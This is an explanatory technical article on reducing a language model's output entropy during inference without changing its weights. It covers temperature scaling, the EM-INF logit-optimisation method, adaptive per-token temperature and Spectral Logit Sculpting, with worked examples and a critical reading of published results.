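# Lowering a language model's output entropy at inference time without changing its weights

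## What does it mean to lower a model's entropy without changing its weights?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine the probability it assigns to each possible word. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread, and it is low when one word has nearly all the probability. Developers can lower entropy by training the model further, which changes its weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged and adjust the probabilities during inference, when the trained model is generating text.

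In 2025 several research groups reported that lowering entropy raised models' scores on math and coding tests, even without giving the models any correct answers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried both further training and adjusting the output at inference time, and training brought much larger gains. The gap has several possible causes. The models may already have had the ability, but random sampling interfered with it. Chance or a badly measured starting point may account for part of the gain. Training may also supply something that adjusting the output cannot.

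### From scores to a word

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen2.5, the family of openly available models behind most of these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 of them. At each step the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called the softmax converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

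$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a segment of length one, divided into a piece for each token that is as long as the token's probability. The most likely token has the longest piece, but the dart can land on another. The program adds the drawn token to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end.

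Suppose a model has just written "7 × 8 =" and its vocabulary has only four tokens, "56", "54", "63" and "48", with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The right answer is the most likely token, but sampling from this distribution will pick a wrong one more than a third of the time.

The entropy of such a distribution is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

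and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. It equals zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely. For four tokens the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats; for Qwen2.5's vocabulary it is about 11.9. The example comes to 0.95 nats.

The simplest way to change that figure is the temperature, a number T by which the program divides all the logits before it applies the softmax. A temperature below 1 stretches the differences between logits, so the likeliest tokens gain probability at the expense of the rest. A temperature above 1 does the reverse. In the example:

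| Temperature | "56" | "54" | "63" | "48" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.46 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy falls steadily as the temperature falls, but the order of the tokens stays the same. The last row is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives both greedy decoding and temperature sampling from a single trade-off between logits and entropy. The softmax at temperature T is the distribution q over tokens that maximises the average logit under q plus T times the entropy of q. At T = 0 the entropy term drops out, so all the probability goes to the top token.

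Small changes at each step compound over a long answer. If a model faced the same four-way choice ten times in a row, it would pick the top token every time in about 1.2% of answers at temperature 1, and in about 23% at temperature 0.5. In a related calculation for a realistic vocabulary, Aboulalaâ assumes that the thousands of implausible tokens together hold only 3% of the probability. A 500-token answer will then almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds on that mistake. Aboulalaâ concludes that a single such token derails the rest of the answer, which is too strong for models that can go back and correct a mistake. Still, the calculation shows why sampling noise might lower scores on long derivations, where one wrong digit can spoil the result.

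Greedy decoding removes the noise but chooses each token without considering what can follow it. Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 0.6 of being A and 0.4 of being B, and the best second token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a two-token answer with probability 0.30, missing the answer starting with B that has probability 0.36. Aboulalaâ notes that greedy decoding also tends to produce flat text and repetitive loops.

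### The assumption that confidence tracks correctness

Lowering entropy adds no information. In the example, halving the temperature raises the chance of a correct answer from 64% to 87%, but only because the correct answer already had the highest logit. If "54" had had the highest logit instead, the same change would have made that error more likely by the same amount. Entropy minimisation is the general name for making a model's predictions more certain without using correct answers. The case for it therefore rests on an assumption, stated by Agarwal and colleagues, that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), splits this assumption into two conditions. The model must already place useful probability on good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the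 kind of problem at hand.

The idea is older than language models. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio wanted to train classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They pointed out that unlabelled examples are uninformative about the right labels without some assumption about how inputs and labels are related. They assumed that the classes are well separated, so a good classifier should rarely be uncertain. Their training objective was to maximise the fit to the labelled examples minus λ times the entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled ones, where λ sets how much the entropy term counts.

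On artificial data drawn from two overlapping clusters, this gave an average error of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% when the same classifier ignored the unlabelled examples and 10.4% when it had every label. The gain was modest, even though the clusters suited the method. Grandvalet and Bengio also tested a case where the assumption was false, with the true boundary running through the middle of each cluster. There, testing candidate values of λ on labelled data led them to choose one close to zero. This effectively switched off the unhelpful entropy term, and the method did about as well as training on the labels alone. Most later methods for language models lack this safeguard because they have no labels.

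*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) uses no labels to adapt a trained image classifier to new conditions, such as blurred or noisy pictures, while the classifier is in use. For each batch of images, it computes the entropy of the predictions and lowers it by adjusting scale and shift parameters that make up less than 1% of the network's total. On ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately degraded photographs, the error fell to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler adaptation that only re-estimates the network's normalisation statistics. However, when a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits was moved to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

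Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues warned that lowering the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, putting all the probability on the most likely class. They avoided it by optimising parameters shared across whole batches of predictions. The trivial solution is also useless for a classifier that reports its top class, because lowering the temperature never changes which class that is. Lowering entropy without changing the weights does make sense for a language model that samples, because sharpening one prediction makes the top token more likely to be chosen, which affects everything the model writes afterwards.

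Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) found in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* that classical entropy minimization with batches still comes to assign too many inputs to classes that are easy for the model, even when the true classes are equally common.

Entropy minimisation became a standalone training method for language models in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, had usually rewarded high entropy to encourage exploration, but three papers from May of that year minimised entropy instead. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on one unlabelled problem for ten steps, on the premise that correct answers generally have lower entropy than incorrect ones. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used negative entropy as the only reward. Agarwal and colleagues added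 a version that lowers entropy without changing the weights.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence correlated with accuracy most strongly over the last few tokens of a response, where the model gives its final answer, and only weakly over the early ones. This partly supports the assumption, but a method that lowers entropy at every step also acts on many tokens where confidence only weakly predicts whether the answer will be right.

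### Three places to lower entropy

Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, is the most direct way to lower entropy. The model writes answers to unlabelled questions, and the training program computes the entropy at each token and changes the weights to reduce it. Agarwal and colleagues call their version EM-FT. In the reinforcement-learning version, EM-RL, the program scores each sampled answer by its negative entropy and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

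The entropy of a model's whole answer equals the sum of its token-by-token entropies, averaged over the answers the model would produce. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the exact gradient of this average has two terms. The first lowers the entropy at each token of a given answer, and the second shifts probability towards answers whose token entropies are already low. EM-FT follows the first term, and the token-level form of EM-RL follows the second.

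The third place to lower entropy is inference. The weights stay fixed, and the program alters the current step's logits just before it draws a token, either by choosing a suitable temperature or, in the method called EM-INF, by optimising the logits themselves. These changes don't carry over to the next question, and the model would still compute the same logits from the same text. Its answers differ only because different tokens are drawn and each one becomes part of the text that the model continues. Training can alter the output more, since new weights can change which token ranks first at any point.

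### Models, scores and tests

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to continue text of all kinds and produces a base model. Further training to follow instructions turns it into an instruct model. The mathematics tests used by Agarwal and colleagues count only what the model writes inside the last "boxed" expression of its response, so a base model can solve a problem and score nothing because it never boxes the answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues remark that some mathematics models start at or near zero for this kind of reason, which makes any later improvement look large. Agarwal and colleagues ran their main mathematics training experiments on a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (7B means seven billion weights). They ran their inference experiments on the instruct models Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct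 for one coding test. The gains from the training and inference experiments therefore have different starting points.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems the model solves with its first answer. Because sampling is random, a second run of the same model can give a different pass@1.

A common alternative to entropy minimisation is self-consistency, which also needs no training. Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and took the most frequent final answer (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, 2022). With Google's PaLM-540B, this solved 74.4% of a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 56.5% for greedy decoding. The method needs one run per sample and works only where answers can be matched and counted, which rules out most programming tasks.

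In that study, PaLM assigned similar length-adjusted probabilities to all its sampled solutions, and Wang, Wei and colleagues concluded that it could not distinguish well between correct and wrong ones. Agreement among varied samples gave information about correctness that the probability of a single solution did not. Newer models may be better calibrated, but the result shows that the assumption about confidence needs checking for each model.

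The inference-time results come from eight tests. The last column gives the number of percentage points that one problem is worth.

| Test | Problems | Content | Points per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | Competition mathematics in seven subjects | 0.20 |
| AMC | 83 | US high-school contest (AMC 12), 2022 and 2023 | 1.20 |
| AIME | 90 | Harder US contest for top AMC scorers, 2022 to 2024 | 1.11 |
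| Minerva | 272 | Undergraduate science and mathematics from MIT courses | 0.37 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | Olympiad mathematics, English text-only subset | 0.15 |
| LeetCode | 180 | Competitive programming, 100 test cases per problem | 0.56 |
| UGPhysics | 372 | Undergraduate physics, semiconductor subset | 0.27 |
| SciCode, main problems | 65 | Research programming in the natural sciences and mathematics | 1.54 |
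| SciCode, subproblems | 288 | The steps that make up the main problems | 0.35 |

MATH-500 comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into its training data and kept 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. In SciCode, a main problem counts as solved only if all of its subproblems are also correct, which keeps main-problem scores very low.

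Agarwal and colleagues label their AIME test "AIME 2024" in the main text, and that year's two exams have 30 problems in total. Their appendix, however, lists 90 problems from three years. The reported scores fit the appendix, because 8.9% is 8 problems out of 90 and no whole number out of 30 gives that figure.

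## How does optimising the logits work, step by step?

Training changes a model's weights by gradient descent. A program measures a loss, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. EM-INF, a method from Agarwal and colleagues, keeps the weights frozen and applies the same procedure to the logits for the next token. The loss is the entropy of the distribution those logits produce.

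For every token of the answer, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the model once on the text so far (a forward pass) to get the logits z.
2. It computes the entropy H of the resulting probabilities. If H is already below a threshold δ, it leaves the logits alone.
3. Otherwise it takes a few gradient steps on z, lowering H a little each time.
4. It applies the softmax to the altered logits and draws a token at random.
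5. It adds the token to the text and discards the altered logits, so the next token starts from fresh ones.

The loss that covers steps 2 and 3 is

$$L(z) = \max\big(H(\text{softmax}(z)),\ \delta\big)$$

Agarwal and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 worked best and that 5 to 15 gradient steps were enough. They compare the procedure to training a one-layer neural network with one parameter for each token in the vocabulary. The derivatives never pass back through the language model.

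The loss depends only on the distribution over the next token, not on what the model will write afterwards. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) optimises logits towards a more informative goal, a reward for the complete sequence. It represents a whole draft answer by its logits and adjusts them by gradient descent to raise that reward. It then resamples the first token from the adjusted logits and repeats the process at the next position. Unlike EM-INF, which needs only the model's own uncertainty, it requires a reward function that can score answers.

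### Which logits rise and which fall

Changing one logit changes every probability, because all the probabilities share the softmax's denominator. If $z_i$ rises slightly, $p_i$ grows at the rate $p_i(1 - p_i)$ and every other $p_j$ shrinks at the rate $p_i p_j$. Putting these rates into the derivative of the entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i(\ln p_i + 1) + p_i\sum_j p_j(\ln p_j + 1) = -p_i(\ln p_i + H)$$

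The second equality holds because the probabilities add up to one and the sum of $p_j \ln p_j$ is −H. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a step of length η changes each logit as follows:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i(\ln p_i + H)$$

In an appendix proof, Agarwal and colleagues use the same update but call $p_i(\ln p_i + H)$ the gradient of the entropy. It is the negative gradient, the direction that lowers entropy.

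The sign of the bracket determines whether a logit rises or falls. The quantity −ln p, often called a token's surprisal, is small for likely tokens and large for unlikely ones. Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by probability. A token's logit therefore rises if the token is less surprising than average, meaning its probability is above the cutoff $e^{-H}$, and falls if it is more surprising. A distribution with entropy H is as uncertain as an even choice among $e^{H}$ tokens, each with a probability equal to this cutoff.

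The factor $p_i$ in front of the bracket scales the change. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 is far more surprising than average, but its logit hardly moves because the bracket is multiplied by 0.00001. A plain gradient step therefore mainly changes the logits of the few tokens that have substantial probability.

Training a model to minimise entropy has a similar effect. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes a right-skewed shift in the trained model's logits, which moves probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

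### A worked example

Suppose the next token can be A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The entropy is about 1.142 nats, so the cutoff $e^{-H}$ is about 0.319. Only A is above it. B is just below it, so its logit goes down slightly even though it is the second most likely token.

The table gives the change in each logit for a step of length 1, computed from the starting probabilities. The next column shows the result of ten plain gradient steps of length 0.1, with the gradient recomputed each time. The last column shows sampling at temperature 0.8, which reaches almost the same entropy.

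| Token | Starting probability | Surprisal (nats) | Logit change per unit step | After ten steps of 0.1 | At temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.22 | 0.581 | 0.554 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.02 | 0.258 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.90 | −0.11 | 0.120 | 0.123 |
| D | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.09 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.142 | | | 1.050 | 1.053 |

The logit changes add up to zero, apart from rounding, as they do for any distribution. A gains and the other three lose, but optimisation takes more from B, the second most likely token, and less from D than a temperature of 0.8 does.

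The difference is much greater for very unlikely tokens. A fifth token with a probability of one in 100,000 would keep about 90% of that probability after the ten steps, but only about 7% at temperature 0.8. The loss after the ten steps comes only from A's rising logit, which enlarges the softmax's denominator. Aboulalaâ blamed the long tail of implausible tokens for derailing long answers, and plain gradient steps of this size do little to shrink that tail.

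The steps also do little when two candidates are almost equally likely. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, both tokens are close to the cutoff, so both brackets are close to zero. Ten steps of 0.1 raise the more likely token's probability only to about 0.516. If the two were exactly tied, their logits would move together and they would stay equally likely to be drawn, however long the optimisation ran.

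Agarwal and colleagues give no learning rate, so these calculations take their step length from a later paper, *Spectral Logit Sculpting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Li, Wang and colleagues ran EM-INF with 10 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, to compare it with their own method of adjusting logits. Neither paper names the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the logits.

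The same published settings can produce a slight adjustment or a strong one, depending on the optimiser. The figures in the table assume plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, also divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. On the first step, this moves nearly every logit by the full learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Ten Adam steps of 0.1 would raise A's logit by about 1 and lower the others by about as much. A's probability would rise to nearly 0.9, and the entropy would fall to about 0.5.

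Plain descent also barely changes the logit of a tail token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, whereas Adam would lower it by about as much as it lowers the logits of B, C and D.

### What the threshold prevents

Without a threshold, the optimiser would keep raising the top token's logit until that token had practically all the probability. Sampling would then be practically the same as greedy decoding, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced the threshold δ to avoid. Once the entropy H falls below δ, the loss equals the constant δ, so its gradient is zero and the logits stop changing.

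For a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.5 nats corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20, 0.3 to about 91 to 9, and 0.1 to about 98 to 2. A threshold in the recommended range therefore leaves the less likely token some chance of being drawn.

The threshold δ also determines whether the program changes the logits at all. Many tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain, such as the second half of a word or a number copied from the line above. Their entropy starts below δ, so the program leaves their logits unchanged. Li and colleagues likewise describe EM-INF as updating the logits only when entropy exceeds the threshold.

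The step length affects how often the threshold also stops an optimisation that is already under way. In the worked example, ten plain steps of 0.1 lower the entropy to 1.05, and reaching the threshold of 0.3 would take several dozen more, so the optimisation hits the step limit long before then. Longer steps, or an optimiser such as Adam, could reach the threshold within the limit, and the last step could then take the entropy slightly below it.

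### Can lower-ranked tokens change places?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that EM-INF is more flexible than lowering the temperature, which never changes the order of the tokens. According to their Proposition 1, optimising the logits always keeps the top token on top and increases its probability, but can reorder the tokens below it when the model is very uncertain.

The top token has the lowest surprisal, so its surprisal can't exceed the average, $H$, and its probability must be at least $e^{-H}$. Its logit therefore never falls. For probabilities above $e^{-H}$, the update $p(\ln p + H)$ grows with $p$, so no other token's logit can rise by more. The logits of tokens with probabilities below $e^{-H}$ fall. The top token therefore keeps its lead after a step of any length, and its probability grows unless every token it competes with is tied with it.

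At low probabilities, the update $p(\ln p + H)$ becomes more negative as p increases from zero, reaches its lowest point at $p = e^{-(H+1)}$, and then rises. The logits of very unlikely tokens barely change because p is tiny, while those of moderately unlikely tokens fall the most. In the worked example, the lowest point is at p ≈ 0.117, between the probabilities of C and D. C's logit falls by 0.113 per unit step and D's by 0.093, so the gap between them narrows.

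The proof then requires the gap to close completely, so it allows the step to be arbitrarily long. With a long enough step, any difference in speed will reverse the order. This shows that a swap is possible, but not whether one would happen with a realistic step.

In the example, a unit step would not swap C and D. C's logit starts ln 3, or about 1.10, above D's, and the step narrows the gap by only about 0.021. A single plain step would have to be more than 53 units long to swap them. After such a step, A would have almost all the probability and C and D would each have about four in a billion, so their order would have no practical effect on the draw.

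The same calculation gives a limit for every distribution. Write u for ln p, so that one step turns a token's logit into $u + \eta e^{u}(u + H)$, apart from a constant that all tokens share. The order of the tokens stays the same as long as this expression increases with u, which means that its derivative must remain positive:

$$1 + \eta\, e^{u}(u + H + 1) > 0$$

The term $e^{u}(u + H + 1)$ is smallest at $u = -(H + 2)$, where it equals $-e^{-(H+2)}$. A plain gradient step can therefore swap two tokens only if

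$$\eta > e^{H+2}$$

Entropy is never negative, so a step size of $e^2$ (about 7.4) or less preserves the order of the tokens in any distribution over any vocabulary. Any number of such steps also preserves it, because each one starts from the order that the last one preserved. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore can't reorder the tokens.

The minimum step length for a swap also rises with entropy. At 1.142 nats, swapping any two tokens requires a step longer than about 23, and at 3 nats it requires one longer than about 148. For a fixed step length, high entropy therefore makes a swap harder, although Agarwal and colleagues expect reordering to matter most when entropy is high.

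This guarantee doesn't cover Adam, because each Adam step also depends on earlier gradients. But Adam makes changes of similar size to most logits, so two tokens would probably swap ranks only if their probabilities were already nearly equal, and such a swap would have little effect.

These limits weaken one of the paper's explanations. EM-INF did better on the research programming problems in SciCode than adaptive temperature, which lowers the temperature until entropy meets a target. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reordering is the likely reason, but they don't report how often tokens changed places. For this explanation to hold with plain gradient descent, the learning rate would have to be above 7.4, more than 70 times the one Li and colleagues used.

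A weaker version of the claim holds, because EM-INF can change the relative odds of lower-ranked tokens in ways that no temperature can, even when it leaves their order alone. In the worked example, C starts three times as likely as D and ends about 2.9 times as likely, whereas any temperature below 1 would have raised the ratio above 3. This change doesn't necessarily help a model reason, since nothing in the loss favours the correct token among the lower-ranked ones.

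Agarwal and colleagues also compare two programs that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for the same SciCode problem. The problem was to build a matrix with increasing values on its diagonal, add random noise to every element, and then make the matrix symmetric by averaging it with its transpose. Without EM-INF, the model's program added noise everywhere except on the diagonal. With EM-INF, its program handled every element correctly and was shorter, with fewer comments. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the error to the model's uncertainty on a task that needs both programming and scientific knowledge.

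A single pair of outputs is weak evidence for that account. Both programs came from random draws, so another ordinary sample might have been correct too. The comparison also doesn't show at which token the programs diverged or how that token's probability had changed. The model might have drawn its top token where it had previously drawn a less likely one, which can happen without any change in the ranking of the tokens.

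### Why sampling is essential, and why its temperature matters

EM-INF never changes the top token, so greedy decoding would produce the same text with or without it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sample tokens after optimising.

The paper's main comparison samples one answer per problem at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness. Dividing the logits by 0.1 multiplies every gap between them by ten. In the worked example, this alone raises A's probability from 0.50 to about 0.994. EM-INF can then change only the few draws that would otherwise have produced another token.

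The size of that difference depends on whether the program divides the logits by the temperature before or after it optimises them. Agarwal and colleagues don't specify the order.

If the temperature is applied first, the optimiser receives an already sharp distribution. The example's entropy falls to about 0.04 nats, below even the lowest recommended threshold, so EM-INF doesn't change it. With a threshold of 0.3 and only two likely tokens, the method would make only small corrections at near-ties, where the runner-up was at least about four fifths as likely as the top token before the temperature was applied.

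If the temperature is applied second, the optimiser works on the model's original probabilities and has more entropy to remove. Ten plain steps of 0.1 followed by a temperature of 0.1 would cut the chance of drawing anything other than A from about 0.6% to 0.03%, which could matter over a long answer with many such choices. But this order defeats the purpose of the threshold. If the optimiser stops at a two-way split of 91 to 9, as it should with a threshold of 0.3, dividing those logits by 0.1 leaves the less likely token with about one chance in ten billion. That is practically the same as greedy decoding.

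When two tokens are nearly tied, it hardly matters whether temperature scaling comes before or after the optimisation steps. A temperature of 0.1 alone changes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to about 0.60 and 0.40, and adding ten plain optimisation steps in either order raises the larger one to roughly 0.65.

The temperature could easily be applied before the optimisation. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, applies the temperature first and then any adjustments that are guaranteed to leave the top token unchanged. EM-INF meets that guarantee, so a developer who added it as one of these adjustments would be optimising logits that the temperature had already sharpened. But vLLM's design doesn't establish what Agarwal and colleagues ran.

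In either order, the reported experiments compare EM-INF with a model that was already close to greedy decoding. They don't measure the method's effect at temperature 1, where the model samples lower-ranked tokens much more often and the optimiser can change the outcome more.

### The cost per token

EM-INF adds little arithmetic to each token, and Agarwal and colleagues call the overhead negligible. They estimate that a forward pass takes about two operations per weight, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion weights. A gradient step on the logits involves a softmax, an entropy and an update, which take perhaps ten operations for each of the 150,000 vocabulary entries. Fifteen such steps take about 22 million operations, less than 0.2% of the forward pass.

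Counting operations can understate the time, because the gradient steps run one after another and the next token can't start until they finish. Li and colleagues measured the speed on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a single data-centre graphics processor. EM-INF generated 16.81 tokens per second, compared with 17.72 for their own method, which works on only the 512 highest logits. EM-INF therefore took about 3 milliseconds, or 5%, longer per token. They give no speed for ordinary sampling, so the full overhead can't be calculated from their figures. They describe entropy minimisation as computationally demanding, but the 5% gap is only modest evidence for that.

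The larger saving in compute comes from generating only one answer. EM-INF uses one forward pass per token, the same as ordinary sampling. Self-consistency with N answers needs about N times as many passes, and so does iterative refinement, in which the model rewrites its earlier solution. Refinement also has to fit the earlier solutions into the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

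EM-INF can be combined with either method, since it changes only how each token is drawn. Agarwal and colleagues found that the benefit of both combinations shrank as they generated more answers or did more rounds of revision. Self-consistency relies on varied solutions, and lowering the entropy makes them more alike. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend EM-INF mainly for tasks where the model is very uncertain and computation is limited.

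## How do temperature and other adjustments lower entropy?

EM-INF lowers entropy with gradient steps on the logits. Adaptive temperature instead divides the logits by a temperature chosen at each token to reduce the entropy by a set fraction. Agarwal and colleagues used it as a comparison for EM-INF.

### Choosing a temperature for every token

Agarwal and colleagues define the temperature as the largest τ that satisfies

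$$H(\text{softmax}(z/\tau)) \le \max\big(\alpha\, H(\text{softmax}(z)),\ \delta\big)$$

The number α is the share of the original entropy that remains, and values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. The floor δ has the same purpose as EM-INF's threshold. Choosing the largest qualifying temperature changes the distribution no more than the target requires.

No simple formula gives τ, but entropy rises with temperature, so the program can find it by bisection:

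1. It computes the original entropy H. If H is at or below δ, it keeps a temperature of 1 and stops.
2. It sets the target to αH or δ, whichever is larger.
3. It tries the temperature halfway between a lower and an upper bound and computes the resulting entropy.
4. If the entropy is too high, the tried temperature becomes the new upper bound. If it is too low, it becomes the new lower bound.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the entropy is within a small tolerance of the target or it has used up its allowed number of tries.

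Besides saving time, the first step prevents the method from raising entropy when H is already below δ. In that case, the largest temperature that satisfies the inequality is above 1, so following the definition literally would increase the entropy.

The distribution from the EM-INF example, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, has an entropy of 1.142 nats. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the target is 0.571. Agarwal and colleagues give no bounds for the search, so this example uses temperatures from 0.05 to 1. The first temperature tried, 0.525, gives an entropy of 0.838, which is too high. The second, about 0.288, gives 0.479, which is too low. The next two give 0.688 and 0.593, and after a few more the search settles near 0.335, where the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.17, 0.02 and 0.001. The temperature would be about 0.40 and the top token's probability 0.75 with α = 0.6, or 0.28 and 0.85 with α =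 0.4.

A temperature this low also removes the tail of implausible tokens, which plain gradient steps leave almost intact. A token that started with a probability of one in 100,000 would end up below one in 100 trillion.

### What a per-token temperature adds

A fixed temperature divides the logits by the same number everywhere, while adaptive temperature varies the divisor to reach a set result. The table compares the two on four distributions, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.3 for the adaptive method and a fixed temperature of 0.335.

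| Starting probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Adaptive temperature | Top token, adaptive | Top token, fixed at 0.335 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.335 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.019 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The fixed temperature makes fairly safe choices almost certain and leaves the close call uncertain. Adaptive temperature does the reverse. To halve the entropy of a 51 to 49 split, the temperature has to fall to 0.019, which turns a lead of two percentage points into one of 78. EM-INF with ten plain steps of 0.1 barely changes that split. Greedy decoding would make the top choice certain in all four cases.

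It is doubtful that sharpening should target close calls, since a tiny lead is weak evidence that the leading token is better. In *ReSET*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before they answer. They split tokens into two groups at an entropy of about 0.6 nats and gave each group its own temperature. Lowering the temperature of the low-entropy group consistently raised accuracy on AIME problems. Changing it for the high-entropy group helped little, and the small gains came from moderate increases.

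The low-entropy tokens were mostly digits and operators, where one wrongly sampled token can ruin a calculation. The high-entropy tokens tended to appear where a solution could reasonably continue in several ways. Lee and colleagues used models compressed to four-bit numbers, and compression moves some probability onto wrong digits, so sharpening may help less in uncompressed models. Still, adaptive temperature skips many of the tokens where they found sharpening useful.

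They also found that a token's entropy doesn't reliably show what kind of token it is, because even a digit can have high entropy in the middle of an uncertain passage. When a reasoning step is unusually uncertain, their method therefore compares each token's entropy with the average for that step. This improved scores by up to 2.6 percentage points on a set of AIME problems.

Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, trained a small separate network to pick one of four temperatures at each token. They kept the language model frozen and rewarded the network for correct final answers. Accuracy on the MATH test rose to 80.8%, from 71.3% with greedy decoding, the best of the fixed strategies without step-by-step prompting. The network's inputs were the model's internal state and the number of tokens left. With entropy as its only input, it reached 72.0%, about the same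 as the fixed strategies.

That second result counts against any rule that sets the temperature from entropy alone, as adaptive temperature does. It comes from a choice of only four temperatures, so a finer rule might do somewhat better. The full network also learned from correct answers, which entropy minimisation does not use. Consistent with the finding about digits, the network made low-entropy tokens nearly deterministic more often and tended to leave high-entropy ones more random. Su and colleagues could not reduce the rest of its behaviour to a simple rule.

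How a method compares with greedy decoding also depends on the model. Lee and colleagues note that reasoning models usually run at temperatures such as 0.6 because greedy decoding lowers their accuracy. A method that lowers entropy without making decoding fully greedy could have a real advantage for such models. If a model does best with greedy decoding, lowering the temperature may only bring its score closer to the greedy score. Temperature doesn't affect the greedy score, so *Entropy Regularization* (2026) uses greedy decoding to check whether entropy training has improved a model in some way beyond lowering its effective sampling temperature.

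If Agarwal and colleagues also used their sampling temperature of 0.1 with adaptive temperature, the method could differ noticeably from plain sampling at 0.1 only when the top tokens were nearly tied. In the four-token example, the combined temperature would be 0.1 or about 0.03, depending on which adjustment came first, and sampling at either temperature is close to greedy decoding.

An older paper, *EDT* (2024), computed the entropy of each next-token distribution and used it to set the temperature. It needed only one model, whereas an earlier technique ran two in parallel. *TempQuant* (2026) describes two methods that adjust the temperature or the sampling rule for other reasons. One learns a temperature for each token to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. The other, Mirostat, holds perplexity (a measure of how surprising the text is) at a target to avoid repetition and incoherence.

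Unlike these methods, the one in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) takes account of what would follow each candidate token. It multiplies each candidate's probability by $e^{-aH}$, where H is the entropy of the next few tokens that would follow it. When a is positive, a lower-ranked candidate with a predictable continuation can become more likely than the top token, which changing the temperature cannot do. Estimating those entropies requires extra runs of the model.

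### Spectral Logit Sculpting

Li and colleagues designed Spectral Logit Sculpting (SLS) to use the recent past instead. It keeps the 512 highest logits from each of the last 16 steps in a buffer, a table of 16 rows and 512 columns. At each new token the program computes the entropy of the current top 512. If it is 0.5 nats or less, the logits stay as they are. Otherwise the program does the following:

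1. It subtracts each column's average from the buffer, leaving only the variation from step to step.
2. It applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the directions along which a table of numbers varies most, and keeps the eight strongest.
3. It splits the current logits into a part that lies along those eight directions and a remainder.
4. It multiplies the first part by a factor s, which is at least 1, multiplies the remainder by 0.85, and adds the two together.

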